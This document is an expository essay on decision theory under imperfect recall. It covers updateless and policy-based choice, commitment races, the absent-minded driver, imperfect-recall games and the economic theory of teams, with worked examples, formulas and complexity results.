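The same method works for the High/Low table. An agent sees how a coin lands and asks for $20 or $10. It gets the money only if it would have asked for the same amount had the coin landed the other way. If it chooses separately for each side of the coin, it may settle on $10 because it expects to ask for $10 on the other side. If it chooses one policy for both sides, it asks for $20 whichever way the coin lands.

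The copies succeed because they run the same program, have the same preferences and break ties the same way. If they ran different programs and were labelled ♠ and ♣ instead of 1 and 2, they might have no common order for listing the policies. Dai thought that agents with different preferences would also need an explicit and fair way to merge those preferences.

### Does a rational agent need to bind herself?

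Before Dai, philosophers had found a similar problem in cases with no predictor. *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) describes a case in which Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time, faster and faster, so that the offers end after a finite time. She may eat whatever she takes, but if she takes infinitely many pieces, God will expel her from the Garden.

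In Meacham's version, the pieces are worth 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and expulsion is worth −10. Suppose Eve is sure that taking one piece will not affect which others she takes. If she takes infinitely many others, refusing the first will not prevent her expulsion, and if she takes only finitely many, accepting it will not get her expelled. Either way, she gains 1/2 by taking it. The same reasoning applies to every piece, so she takes them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9, whereas refusing them all would have left her with 0.

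The problem depends on there being no last piece. If there were a hundred pieces and God expelled Eve only for taking all of them, she could take 99 and avoid expulsion by refusing the last. With infinitely many pieces, no single choice affects whether she is expelled.

If Eve can bind herself at the start, she can commit to taking only the first ten pieces, which is worth about 0.999. No plan is best, since she could always add another piece, but any such plan is far better than −9. Merely intending to stop after ten would not help, because she would again gain by taking the eleventh piece when it arrived.

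Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that Eve is fully rational even when she gets herself expelled. They say such agents suffer "not for their irrationality, but for their inability to self bind". To make this easier to accept, they replace Eve with infinitely many advisors in separate cubicles, each of whom decides about one piece and cares only about Eve's good. Advisor 37 cannot influence the others, so he should recommend taking piece 37. They also argue that a series of choices cannot be irrational unless at least one of the choices is, because people only ever face particular decisions at particular times.

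One may doubt that this leaves Eve rational. Bartha, Barker and Hájek show in *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* that people in such cases are open to a money pump, a series of trades that each look good but together lose money. People with circular preferences are also open to money pumps, and philosophers usually count such preferences as a clear sign of irrationality.

Meacham objects to the general principle behind the defence, that a bad result is no mark against a decision theory if it arises only for agents who cannot bind themselves. An Eve who can bind herself has extra options and so faces a different problem. Telling the Eve who cannot that she would be fine with those options doesn't help her, any more than telling her that she would be fine if she were omniscient. The defence would succeed if no theory could save her without binding, but Meacham constructs one that does.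 He defines the *cohesive expected utility* of a policy σ as

$$CoEU(\sigma)=\sum_w c_0(w:\sigma)\,u_0(w)$$

where *u*₀ is the agent's initial utility function and *c*₀(*w*:σ) is the initial probability of outcome *w* on the supposition that she follows σ. The supposition can be causal or evidential, so there are two versions of the theory. At each moment she should do what the best policy tells her to do, which is what she would have bound herself to do if she could. Eve may then stop after a finite number of pieces, though she has no ropes.

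This differs from resolute choice, where a person follows a plan because she adopted it. Suppose you first hear of the mugger's game after the coin has landed tails. You have no earlier plan to follow, but a cohesive or updateless agent still pays, because paying would have been the best policy. Meacham points out that such an agent only has to apply the rule now, and needs no willpower, foresight or past commitment.

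She also has to be someone who will apply it later. Meacham admits that the theory gives awkward advice to an alcoholic who likes the atmosphere at her local bar but expects that she would start drinking there. It tells her to go, because the best policy is to go and not drink, even though she believes she will probably break that policy once she arrives. The theory assumes she has the control that Ulysses lacked. When she lacks it too, the theory gives worse advice than sophisticated choice, which would tell her to stay home.

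### Why follow the policy once you know more?

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* retells, with some changes, an example by the philosopher William MacAskill in which you must open one of two transparent boxes. Opening the right-hand box will cover your living room in glitter, which will take hours to clean up. The left-hand box contains a bomb that will burn you to death if you open it. A predictor, now long dead, had a rule for filling the left-hand box: he would put a bomb in it if he expected you to choose the right-hand box, and leave it empty otherwise. His chance of error was one in a trillion trillion.

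Judged in advance, a policy of choosing the left-hand box carries a 10⁻²⁴ chance of burning to death, while a policy of choosing the right-hand box makes hours of cleaning almost certain. Most people accept larger risks for smaller benefits whenever they cross a road, so on ordinary values the left-hand box is the better policy. But when you can see the bomb in the left-hand box, following that policy means burning to death to avoid some cleaning. An updateless agent follows it anyway, and so does an agent who uses *functional decision theory*, a related theory by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares.

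Many philosophers think this refutes such theories. Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, rejects the underlying assumption that we should judge a pattern of behaviour by how well it serves the agent. In a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, most people who take only the large box leave with $1 million, and most who take both leave with $1,000. Schwarz thinks those who leave with $1 million have benefited from being irrational. He considers it rational to take both boxes because doing so gets you $1,000 more, whatever you see in them.

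*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* offers a compromise by treating the updateless rule as one very general precommitment to do whatever it would have been good to commit to earlier. Everyone can agree that making this commitment now would be good, since it would protect you from blackmailers who threaten only people they expect to pay. Nobody then has to call it rational to open the box with the bomb. You would open it out of loyalty to your past self, if you could bring yourself to do it at all. This lets both sides keep their views about rationality, but it brings back the question of whether an old plan should bind you now. It also gives no guidance to someone who has not made the commitment and is already looking at the bomb.

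Meacham has a more direct answer for people who ask why they should act on their initial beliefs rather than their current ones. If they assume that a reasonable act maximizes expected utility by their current beliefs, they have assumed the theory in dispute. He thinks we should accept a decision theory to the extent that its verdicts are intuitively correct. By that standard, Eve's apple supports choosing whole policies and the bomb counts against it, so the case for it depends on how much weight each example deserves.

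### Whose prior?

If we rank policies using a prior, a different prior may change the ranking. In counterfactual mugging, someone whose prior probability of heads is *h* should pay only if 10,000*h* exceeds 100(1 − *h*), which requires *h* to be above about 1%. A person who began life convinced that coins almost always land tails should therefore refuse, whatever she has since learned about coins.

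Meacham thinks it would be arbitrary to choose a policy using the beliefs an agent happened to start with. He prefers to use the beliefs she ought to have if she had no evidence, or the initial beliefs of an ideal person in her situation. Philosophers disagree about whether there is a single set of probabilities that everyone without evidence ought to have. If there isn't, two people with the same evidence and tastes may rightly follow different policies.

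Which policy is best to choose in advance also depends on attitudes to risk. Suppose the mugger offers a prize of $200 instead of $10,000. Someone who values money linearly pays for any prize above $100. Someone with $1,000 whose utility is the logarithm of her wealth pays for any prize above $111.11. The philosopher Lara Buchak has proposed a rule that lets cautious people give less weight to the chance of doing better than the worst outcome. If they square that chance, a half counts as a quarter, and they pay only for prizes above $300. They would therefore refuse the $200 offer even when choosing in advance.

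The best policy may also depend on who is choosing it. In *Weird Random Newcomb Problem*, a program learns that the predictor decided whether to fill the large box by running a copy of the program's code. From the program's point of view, taking one box seems best. But the predictor picked that code at random, so what a programmer writes cannot make the predictor more likely to run her program. She does better to write a program that always takes both boxes.

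### Commitment races

Choosing a policy in advance can be disastrous when several people do it. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. Suppose your payoffs are as follows, and the other driver's are the mirror image.

| | Other driver swerves | Other driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **You swerve** | 0 | −1 |
| **You go straight** | 1 | −10 |

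If the other driver can tell what you will do and responds in her own interest, you do better by committing to go straight, because she will then swerve. But she can reason the same way about you. The result is a *commitment race*, in which each of you wants to commit before the other does, and you crash if you both commit.

An updateless agent can end up in such a crash without making any mistake by its own standards. Suppose each driver's prior gives a probability *y* that the other will respond to her policy and a probability 1 − *y* that the other will go straight regardless. Always going straight is worth *y* − 10(1 − *y*), and always swerving is worth −1, because the other driver goes straight in either case. Going straight is better if *y* is above 9/11 (about 0.82). If both drivers put *y* at 0.9, they will both go straight and get −10. Either could have avoided this by first finding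 out the other's policy, but if a driver is known to do that, others have a reason to commit to going straight against her.

In *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Soto (2024) argues that this difficulty is general. The more your actions depend on what you learn, the better you can respond to others, but the easier it becomes for them to exploit you. No rule for balancing these effects works for all prior beliefs, so agents with different priors will balance them differently and may fail to coordinate. They also have to choose before they can learn whether their priors are compatible.

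Yudkowsky replied that an updateless agent has no reason to fear information. It responds to news as its past self would have wanted, and the news should do no harm unless someone else accepts a loss to punish the agent for having it. Soto agrees that the agent may learn whatever it likes, but argues that its past self must still decide which actions should depend on what it learns, and may decide badly.

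Soto also doubts that greater intelligence will solve the problem. As a Go player becomes more intelligent, beating a human gets easier, but beating a copy of oneself does not. Bargaining is more like playing against a copy, because better reasoners are better both at finding safe agreements and at getting a larger share for themselves. The ability to find safe agreements might grow faster, but Soto thinks this further assumption needs its own argument.

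### How much should one think before choosing?

The best time to choose a policy is hard to identify even when a single agent faces a predictor. Suppose the mugger replaces the coin with a distant digit of π, counting even as heads and odd as tails. Before calculating the digit, you give each result a probability of one half, and you would want to be someone who pays. After calculating it, you know that the digit is odd and had to be. You will pay only if you choose as you would have before calculating it.

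In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, Demski (2017) proposes an agent that thinks briefly, chooses a policy for using the results of further calculation, and then thinks for much longer. If the digit is too hard to calculate in the short first stage, the agent chooses to pay. The method also handles a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has more computing time than the predictor. An agent that used all its time before choosing could work out whether the large box was full and would then take both boxes, as the predictor would expect. An agent that chooses its policy early enough commits to taking one box and gets the million.

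Demski calls the method a dirty trick. It works only if the agent chooses after its beliefs have become sensible but before it learns the things it would do better not to react to, and Demski has no general way to find that moment. More stages of thinking between the first and the last might help in practice, but Soto doubts they could remove the problem. An agent can't know exactly which facts to ignore without already having thought about them, unless it was lucky in its prior.

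One proposed compromise is to update on calculations but not on observations. Such an agent pays when the mugger tosses a coin but refuses when she uses a digit of π that it has already calculated. It never has a reason to avoid thinking, so it would not rush to commit before considering what the other side might do. Soto objects that the boundary between calculation and observation may be unclear, and that other agents may still gain by committing before they think. Defenders accept that such an agent will sometimes lose money. If it expects to meet many muggers who use digits of π, it can still make an ordinary precommitment to pay them, provided it does so before calculating the digits.

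## Is one agent who forgets the same as a team?

In bridge, two partners want the same result but cannot see each other's cards. In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern still treated each partnership as a single player. This player sees only the hand of the partner whose turn it is, so it has to forget each hand as it turns to the other. Conversely, the forgetful person who chooses High or Low can be treated as two people in separate rooms.

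### What counts as forgetting

The mathematician Harold Kuhn gave the standard definition in 1953. For each decision point *h*, list what the player has experienced on the way there: the information sets it passed through, in order, and what it did at each. Call this list exp(*h*). The player has *perfect recall* if

$$\exp(h)=\exp(h')\quad\text{whenever } h \text{ and } h' \text{ lie in the same information set}$$

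and *imperfect recall* otherwise. A card player who has never seen the opponent's hand can still have perfect recall. The person with the two passwords does not, because Tuesday's information set contains one point with High on its list and another with Low. The bridge partnership forgets cards it has seen. An *absentminded* player even forgets whether it has already made the choice in front of it, so that one information set contains two points on the same path.

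Battigalli (1997) notes that game theorists came to regard perfect recall as a requirement of rationality, especially after Reinhard Selten's 1975 article. By that standard, a bridge partnership is irrational even when neither partner makes a mistake.

Kuhn also compared two ways to randomise. A player can choose a whole policy at random at the start and then follow it, or choose an action at random separately at each information set. He proved that with perfect recall, each method can produce any probabilities of outcomes that the other can. This is because a player who remembers her earlier draws can let later ones depend on them, which a forgetful player can't do. In High/Low, one coin toss between "High both days" and "Low both days" never produces a mismatch and is worth 1.5 on average. A separate toss each day produces a mismatch half the time and is worth 0.75 on average.

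The person choosing passwords can ignore this, because choosing High both days beats any lottery. It matters when an opponent is trying to predict the player. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a footballer who picks a side before the whistle, forgets it, and picks again just before she kicks. She scores only if both picks agree and the goalkeeper jumps the other way. If one coin toss settles both picks, she scores half the time whatever the goalkeeper does, but if she tosses a coin for each pick, she scores only a quarter of the time. If she always shot left to avoid mismatches, the goalkeeper would always jump left. With separate draws, the game has no Nash equilibrium.

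An equilibrium reappears if a separate self makes each pick and controls nothing else. When everyone tosses a coin, neither self can gain by changing only her own pick. Lambert and colleagues prove that this kind of equilibrium exists in every finite game, however forgetful the players are.

### A separate player for every information set

Kuhn's *agent form* systematically divides an agent into several players, one for each information set, and gives each player the original agent's payoff. They resemble Strotz's brothers, who took turns running the family estate, except that these players all want exactly the same thing.

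Dividing an agent with perfect recall into separate selves loses nothing. If no self can improve the result by changing only her own action once her information set is reached, the whole policy is optimal. This property, which Piccione and Rubinstein call "no single improvement," lets us solve a long problem one choice at a time.

With imperfect recall, the policy that is best ex ante is still an equilibrium among the selves, because if one self changes its choice, the result is another policy, which cannot be better. But an equilibrium need no longer be the best policy, as Low on both days shows. Tewolde and colleagues use the same payoffs for a forgetful agent and for a two-person team, and point out that the loss from a bad equilibrium has no limit. If we raise the prize for High on both days from 2 to a million, Low on both days remains an equilibrium worth 1.

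How well the selves can do also depends on what information they can pass to each other. In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) imagine a field officer who can see the enemy and an artillery officer who cannot. Suppose the enemy is equally likely to attack from the left or the right. If the attack comes from the left, the field officer can withdraw, which is worth 2, or hold and rely on the guns. If it comes from the right, she has to hold. When she holds, firing at the correct side is worth 3 if the attack is from the left and 4 if it is from the right, and firing at the wrong side is worth nothing.

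If the officers cannot communicate, their best policy is to withdraw from an attack on the left and always aim the guns right, which is worth 3 on average. But once the field officer sees the enemy on the left, she would rather hold and have the guns fire left, which is worth 3 instead of 2. Battigalli asks how she could arrange this, since the artillery officer cannot see that the plan has changed. On this view, a self who reconsiders the plan can change only her present action, because her later selves would still follow the original plan.

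Piccione and Rubinstein agree that this suits a team with poor communications, but reply that people who cannot pass on information may still be able to pass on orders. The field officer may be able to signal "fire left" even if she cannot describe what she sees. Similarly, a person may forget the details of a report but remember what she decided to do about it. In the example, an order that gets through raises the average from 3 to 3.5. So before we treat a forgetful person as a team, we have to know whether she forgets her decisions as well as her reasons for them.

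### The absent-minded driver

Absentmindedness causes a harder problem. Piccione and Rubinstein introduced it with a driver who sits in a bar planning his trip home. Leaving the highway at the first exit takes him to a dangerous area, worth 0. The second exit takes him home, worth 4. If he drives past both, he spends the night at a motel, worth 1. The exits look the same to him, and when he reaches one he cannot remember whether he has already passed the other.

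Because both exits lie in one information set, his policy must treat them alike. Always leaving is worth 0 and always driving on is worth 1. He can do better by randomising. If he drives on with probability *p* at each exit, his plan is worth

$$V(p)=4p(1-p)+p^2=4p-3p^2$$

The driver's expected payoff is highest at *p* = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. Randomising helps because it is his only way to do different things at the two exits. Isbell proved that a single decision-maker who is not absentminded never needs to randomise.

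In the simplest case, the driver cannot randomise and has planned to drive on. When he reaches an exit, he thinks it is equally likely to be the first or the second, because his plan takes him past both. Leaving is worth 2 on average and driving on is worth 1, so he wants to abandon his plan, although his preferences haven't changed and he knew he would reach an exit.

The difficulty remains if he can randomise. With *p* = 2/3, he reaches the first exit on every trip and the second on two trips out of three. Three out of every five exits he sees are therefore first exits, so he gives a probability of 3/5 to being at the first. If he thinks he can now choose a new *p* for this exit and any later one, he expects

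$$\tfrac{3}{5}(4p-3p^2)+\tfrac{2}{5}(4-3p)$$

This expected payoff is highest at *p* = 1/3, where it is 1.8, compared with 1.6 if he keeps to 2/3. The only plan he would not want to revise this way is to drive on with probability 4/9, but that plan is worth only about 1.19 when judged from the bar.

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny that there is any paradox. In their view, the driver can decide only what to do at the exit where he is. If this is the first exit, he will have forgotten any new resolution by the time he reaches the second. He should therefore assume that he drives on with probability 2/3 at the other exit, whatever he does now. His two options are then worth

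$$\text{leave: }\tfrac{3}{5}\cdot 0+\tfrac{2}{5}\cdot 4=1.6$$

$$\text{drive on: }\tfrac{3}{5}\left(\tfrac{1}{3}\cdot 4+\tfrac{2}{3}\cdot 1\right)+\tfrac{2}{5}\cdot 1=1.6$$

Since they are equal, he has no reason to change his plan. A companion paper, *The Forgetful Passenger*, restates the conclusion that the best decision at the planning stage is also the best at the action stage.

Piccione and Rubinstein find this assumption possible but not compelling. The driver will face identical circumstances at the next exit, so changing his mind at this one may tell him something about what he will do there. The solution also works only if he can randomise. If he can't, no plan is stable, even when he changes only one choice. A driver who plans to drive on would rather leave, as before. One who plans to leave can infer that he is at the first exit, so he would rather drive on and leave at the next.

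Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, asks in a post also called *The Absent-Minded Driver* why the driver does not follow the plan he made at the bar, either by remembering it or by working it out again. An updateless agent does this without having to estimate which exit it has reached. Piccione and Rubinstein agree that committing to the plan is the right rule of behaviour. The dispute is about whether someone who reasons afresh at the exit can reach the same answer.

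### Reasoning from inside the problem

The answer depends partly on what the driver thinks his present choice implies about his other choices. A causal decision theorist holds that changing his action now leaves his actions at other visits as they were. An evidential decision theorist holds that whatever he does now is what he does on every visit to the same information set, past or future. (The calculation that led to 1/3 mixed the two, because it let a new choice affect later exits but not earlier ones.)

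It also depends on how he forms beliefs about where he is. He can count visits to exits, as he did to get 3/5, or he can count trips. Every trip includes at least one exit, so seeing an exit does not tell him what kind of trip he is on. If *p* is 2/3, one trip in three ends at the first exit and the rest reach both. If he splits the probability of the longer trips equally between their two exits, his probability of being at the first is 1/3 + 1/2 × 2/3 = 2/3.

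Philosophers call the two methods *thirding* and *halving*, after the Sleeping Beauty problem. In that problem, experimenters wake a woman once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and make her forget any earlier waking. When they ask her how likely heads is, she answers one third if she counts wakings and one half if she counts tosses.

The driver's reasoning settles on these probabilities of driving on:

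| | Counts visits | Counts trips |
|---|---|---|
| **Causal** | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| **Evidential** | 0.53 | 0.67 |

Only two of the four combinations agree with the plan the driver made at the bar. These are the evidential driver who counts trips and the causal driver who counts visits. The first values each *p* at 4*p* − 3*p*², just as he did when planning. An evidential driver who counts visits instead maximises (8*p* − 6*p*²)/(1 + *p*), which counts a trip twice if it reaches both exits, although he receives the payoff only once. A causal driver who counts trips gives too much weight to being at the first exit, so he drives on too often.

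Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer established general conditions under which an agent deciding partway through agrees with the plan made at the start. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) sets out and reproves the results. The best ex ante policy is always stable for an evidential agent who counts trips. Any policy stable for that agent is also stable for a causal agent who counts visits. Neither statement holds in reverse.

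A causal agent can stick with a bad plan on a highway with three exits. Suppose home is at the third exit and worth 6, and every other outcome is worth 0. Driving on with probability *p* at each exit is then worth 6*p*²(1 − *p*), which peaks at 8/9 when *p* = 2/3. But if the driver plans to leave at every exit, driving on just once means he leaves at the second exit and still gets 0, so a causal agent sees no reason to change. An evidential agent considers changing his behaviour at all three exits together, so he sees that randomising is better.

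The evidential agent can also get stuck whenever improvement requires a change at two information sets. He has no reason to leave Low/Low, because his choice on Monday is no evidence about his choice on Tuesday. The causal and evidential versions always agree where there is no absentmindedness, as in High/Low. Tewolde and colleagues also show that the policies that are stable for an evidential agent who counts trips are the Nash equilibria of a game in which each information set is a player and all players share one payoff. The comparison with a team is therefore exact, even for an absentminded agent.

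### How hard is it to find the best policy?

With perfect recall, a computer can find the best policy in time that grows polynomially with the size of the decision tree. Forgetting makes the problem NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. Tewolde and colleagues prove that the problem remains NP-hard even when the agent is never absentminded, has only two actions at each information set, and faces a tree just four levels deep. One of their proofs shows that the forgetful agent's problem is hard because it contains the problem of finding the best joint policy for a team of players with a common payoff, which was already known to be hard.

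Finding a stable policy is easier, as long as we do not insist on the best one. The 2024 paper by Tewolde and colleagues brings together the results for a single agent:

| Goal | Very high precision | Moderate precision |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether some policy reaches a target value | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Find a policy stable for an evidential agent | PLS-complete, if the number of actions at each information set is bounded | polynomial time, under the same condition |
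| Find a policy stable for a causal agent | CLS-complete | polynomial time |

PLS and CLS are classes of problems that we can solve by making improvements until none is left, though this may take an enormous number of steps. Very high precision means the permitted error can be exponentially small in the size of the tree.

In February 2026, *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* reported tests of such methods on 61 problems of three kinds. In the first kind, a tester may run an AI agent in simulations before deploying it, and the agent can neither tell simulation from deployment nor remember earlier runs. In the second, an agent searches a network for hidden groups and, to protect privacy, must forget anyone it checked who didn't belong to one. This resembles a game of Battleship in which you forget your misses. The third kind consists of randomly generated trees. The largest trees for which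 the paper lists results have about 23 million nodes.

Gurobi, a commercial program that guarantees the best policy if it finishes, finished on only 28% of the problems. The other methods search for policies that are stable for a causal agent, and adjust the choice at each information set separately. One of them, *regret matching*, keeps a running total at each information set of how much better each action would have done than the current mixture, and favours the actions with the largest totals.

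| Method | Reached a stable policy | Found the best value of any method |
|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | 28% | 36% |
| Gradient descent | 72% | 44% |
| AMSGrad, an adaptive form of gradient descent | 98% | 61% |
| Regret matching+ | 90% | 70% |

In every listed case where Gurobi finished, adjusting each choice separately also found the best policy, usually in about a second or less. But on one random tree with 42,000 nodes, Gurobi had found a policy worth 0.69 when it ran out of time, while none of the other listed methods got above 0.65. The paper also constructs a problem on which gradient descent and regret matching settle on a policy arbitrarily far below the best. Selves who each adjust only their own choice therefore often act like one good planner, but they aren't guaranteed to.

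### Where the equivalence stops

The agent form gives every player the same payoff by assumption. This is reasonable for a forgetful person, since Monday's and Tuesday's selves will use the same password. Forgetting alone doesn't make their interests differ, though something else, such as impatience, might. But team members usually have interests of their own. Describing the two suspects in the Prisoner's Dilemma as one forgetful player who wants to maximize their total payoff would leave out the fact that each gains by informing on the other.

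Unlike Ana and Ben in their separate rooms, a forgetful person may also have had a chance to choose the whole policy, as the driver did at the bar. If the driver still remembers his plan, he can solve High/Low in a way that Ana and Ben cannot. Information sets do not specify whether he remembers it, because they record what an agent knows about events, not about its own policy. Piccione and Rubinstein credit Joseph Halpern with a richer model that makes this knowledge explicit.

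Forgetting can have the same effect as precommitment. Wittbrodt (2026), in *Bargaining with Absentmindedness*, considers a negotiation with a deadline, in which one side makes an offer each round and the other accepts or refuses. A responder who knows that it is the last round will accept a poor offer, because the alternative is nothing. The proposer can foresee this and never needs to concede. But a responder who cannot tell which round it is may reasonably refuse poor offers in every round, in the hope of a better one, and the proposer may then concede at once. Wittbrodt shows that such a bargainer acts like someone who committed in advance to one rule for all rounds. A committee that knows the date can be in the same position if its mandate lists which proposals it can accept and does not mention the deadline. In some equilibria, however, the two sides hold out for too long and the deal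 collapses.

Finally, team members can tell themselves apart. The economist Itzhak Gilboa proposed replacing the driver with two agents who each make at most one choice, with chance deciding which of them meets the first exit. Neither knows who is first. If they must follow the same policy, the best they can do is drive on with probability 2/3, as the driver does. But they can do better by agreeing that Ana will always leave and Ben will always drive on. Half the time Ana comes first, and they get 0. The other half, Ben drives past the first exit and Ana leaves at the second, and they get 4. Their average payoff is 2, and Piccione and Rubinstein point out that the driver can't achieve this much with any plan.

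The team does better because its members have names, not because there are two of them. If the highway authority put a red light at one exit and a blue light at the other, at random, the driver still would not know which exit he had reached. But he could leave at red and drive on at blue, and that policy would also be worth 2.

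## How can a team with scattered information choose as one?

In the 1950s the economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner developed a theory of groups whose members differ only in what they have seen. Marschak (1955), in *Elements for a Theory of Teams*, studied such groups as a particularly simple form of organization. Members of a *team* share one objective and one set of prior beliefs, but each receives a private signal and controls only part of what the team does. If member *i* sees *y*ᵢ and follows the policy γᵢ, the team's expected payoff is

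$$J(\gamma_1,\dots,\gamma_n)=E\big[u(x,\gamma_1(y_1),\dots,\gamma_n(y_n))\big]$$

where *x* is the state of the world. A *team optimum* is a combination of policies that makes *J* as large as possible.

### One plan, two minds

Suppose Ana and Ben each toss a fair coin, and each sees only their own result before deciding whether to act. If both coins land heads, they win only if exactly one of them acts. Otherwise, they win only if both act or neither does.

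If they agree never to act, they lose only when both coins land heads, so they win three times out of four. No plan does better. To win whenever at least one coin lands tails, Ana's choice on heads must match Ben's on tails, which must match Ana's on tails, which must match Ben's on heads. But then Ana and Ben make the same choice on heads, so they lose when both coins land heads.

Ana and Ben would always win if she told him how her coin landed. She would never act, and he would act only when both coins were heads. If a win pays $100, her message is worth $25 to the team. Marschak and Radner study this kind of problem in *Economic Theory of Teams*, asking which information a team should gather and who should receive it.

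The pair already counts as one agent under the three tests of unity. Their plan covers both people's choices, they rank all plans the same way, and they carry out the best one. But they can still have different beliefs. If Ana's coin lands heads and Ben's lands tails, Ana thinks there is an even chance that both are heads, while Ben knows that they are not.

They also both need to stick to the plan. When Ana sees heads and expects Ben never to act, she wins half the time whether she acts or not, so she may feel free to act. Ben can reason the same way. If only one of them acts on heads, they still win three times out of four. If both do, they win only when both coins land tails, which happens one time in four.

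### Improving a plan one member at a time

A *person-by-person optimum* is a combination of policies that no member can improve by changing only their own policy. Every team optimum has this property, but so does Low/Low in the High/Low game. Members who take turns improving their own policies may therefore stop before they reach a team optimum.

Radner found conditions under which this cannot happen. The theorem, as *Optimal Solutions to Infinite-Player Stochastic Teams and Mean-Field Teams* (2018) states it, applies to *static* teams, in which no member's action affects what another member sees. The payoff must be a smooth and concave function of all the actions together, so its graph is like a dome, without creases or separate peaks, and a point that is level in each member's direction is the top. The theorem also requires a technical condition, which later authors relaxed.

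Suppose a firm has two shops. Ana sees how far demand at her shop is above or below normal, *y*₁, and Ben sees the same for his, *y*₂. The two figures are independent and average zero. Ideally both managers would change their prices by *y*₁ + *y*₂, and the firm also loses money if the prices differ. If Ana changes her price by *a* and Ben changes his by *b*, the firm loses

$$(a-y_1-y_2)^2+(b-y_1-y_2)^2+(a-b)^2$$

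Ana expects *y*₂ to be zero on average. If she also expects Ben's change to average zero, her best choice is *a* = *y*₁/2, a compromise between following her own figure and staying close to him. By the same reasoning, Ben chooses *b* = *y*₂/2. Neither can do better by changing policy alone, and the loss is smooth and convex (bowl-shaped), so by Radner's theorem no other pair of policies, however complicated, does better.

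Both of the theorem's conditions on the payoff matter. Suppose two people lift a table and their payoff is the height of the lower end. This payoff is concave but has a crease where the two ends are level. If both ends are half a metre up, neither person gains by lifting further alone, though both would gain by lifting together. In High/Low, if Ana chooses High with probability *p* and Ben with probability *q*, their average payoff is 2*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*), which is smooth but not concave, because it has separate peaks at High/High and Low/Low.

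When signals are normally distributed and costs are quadratic, as in the shops example, some optimal policies are linear, meaning each member's action is a straight-line function of the signal. But *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems* notes that John Tsitsiklis and Michael Athans proved the general static problem NP-hard.

### When an action is also a message

Witsenhausen (1968), in *A Counterexample in Stochastic Optimum Control*, showed what can go wrong when one member's action affects what another sees. In a version with convenient numbers, chance picks *x* from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 10. Ana sees *x* and may move it to a new value *f*(*x*), at a cost of one hundredth of the square of the distance. Ben receives a reading of the new value with a random error *v*, which has standard deviation 1, and has to guess the value. The team also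 pays the square of his error. If *g* is Ben's policy, the expected cost is

$$E\Big[\tfrac{1}{100}\big(x-f(x)\big)^2+\big(f(x)-g(f(x)+v)\big)^2\Big]$$

If Ben knew what Ana had seen, the cost would be zero, because she could leave the number alone and he could name it. It was also well known that a single decision-maker with perfect memory needs only linear policies in problems of this type, and some people conjectured that teams do too.

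| What Ana does | Cost of moving | Cost of Ben's error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the number alone | 0 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Moves it to 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Moves positive numbers to 10 and negative ones to −10 | 0.40 | almost 0 | 0.40 |

No pair of linear policies has a cost below 0.99. The plan in the last row has less than half that cost because Ana's move also serves as a message to Ben. The two possible values are 20 apart and the reading is usually off by about 1, so Ben can almost always tell which one she chose.

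The best linear pair is also a person-by-person optimum. Witsenhausen showed that if one member's policy is linear, the other's best response is linear too, so neither can do better by changing policy alone. The cost is smooth and convex in Ana's and Ben's actions, as Radner's theorem requires, but the team is not static. Changing Ana's policy changes what Ben's readings mean, and the cost is not convex in the policies.

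Witsenhausen proved that a best pair of policies exists but did not find it. He got lower costs by letting Ana move the number to one of several values instead of two. His computer experiments suggested that there are many, perhaps infinitely many, policies that small changes cannot improve. According to *Joint Communication and Control* (2024), later work showed that in the best plan a larger *x* always leads to a larger *f*(*x*), which rules out any plan that uses only a few values. *General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure* (Telsang, Djouadi and Charalambous, 2025) writes the conditions for a person-by-person optimum as a pair of equations and solves them numerically. The results confirm that linear policies are best for some costs and spreads but not others.

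### An imagined coordinator

Sharing some of their information can make the search easier for members. *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis, 2012) gives an example in which two members see the same public signal and each also sees a private one. Every signal is either 0 or 1, and each member has two possible actions. A member can face four situations and so has 2⁴ = 16 policies, which gives the pair 16² = 256 combinations.

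A coordinator who sees only the public signal could give each member a rule that says what to do for each value of the private signal. There are four such rules, so she has 16 pairs to choose from. She can find the best pair for a public signal of 0 without considering what she would do if it were 1, because the two cases contribute separate terms to the expected cost. She therefore has to evaluate only 16 + 16 = 32 pairs.

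The members don't need a real coordinator. Each member sees everything a coordinator would see, so each can work out the coordinator's full instructions and follow their own part. They only have to break ties the same way, as the two numbered copies must in Wei Dai's example.

When the team acts repeatedly, the method works as follows.

1. Separate what all the members know from what each knows privately. The coordinator knows only the common part and never forgets it.
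2. From this common information, work out how likely she should think each state of the world and each combination of private information.
3. Have her choose a rule for each member, which Nayyar and colleagues call a *prescription*. It assigns an action to everything the member might know privately.
4. Let the members act on their rules. Add whatever becomes public to the common information, update her probabilities, and repeat.

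The coordinator now faces a *partially observable Markov decision process*, a standard problem in which a single agent makes a series of choices without seeing the full state of the world. The coordinator can solve it by working backwards from the last choice, as one person with perfect recall could.

In the last step, the coordinator uses her own rules to interpret what the members do. Suppose that in the coin game Ana can first raise a flag that Ben can see. The flag means nothing by itself, but if the coordinator tells Ana to raise it only when her coin lands heads, Ben can infer heads from a raised flag. If the flag goes up, the coordinator tells Ana not to act and Ben to act only if his own coin landed heads. If it stays down, she tells both not to act. With these instructions, they now win every time.

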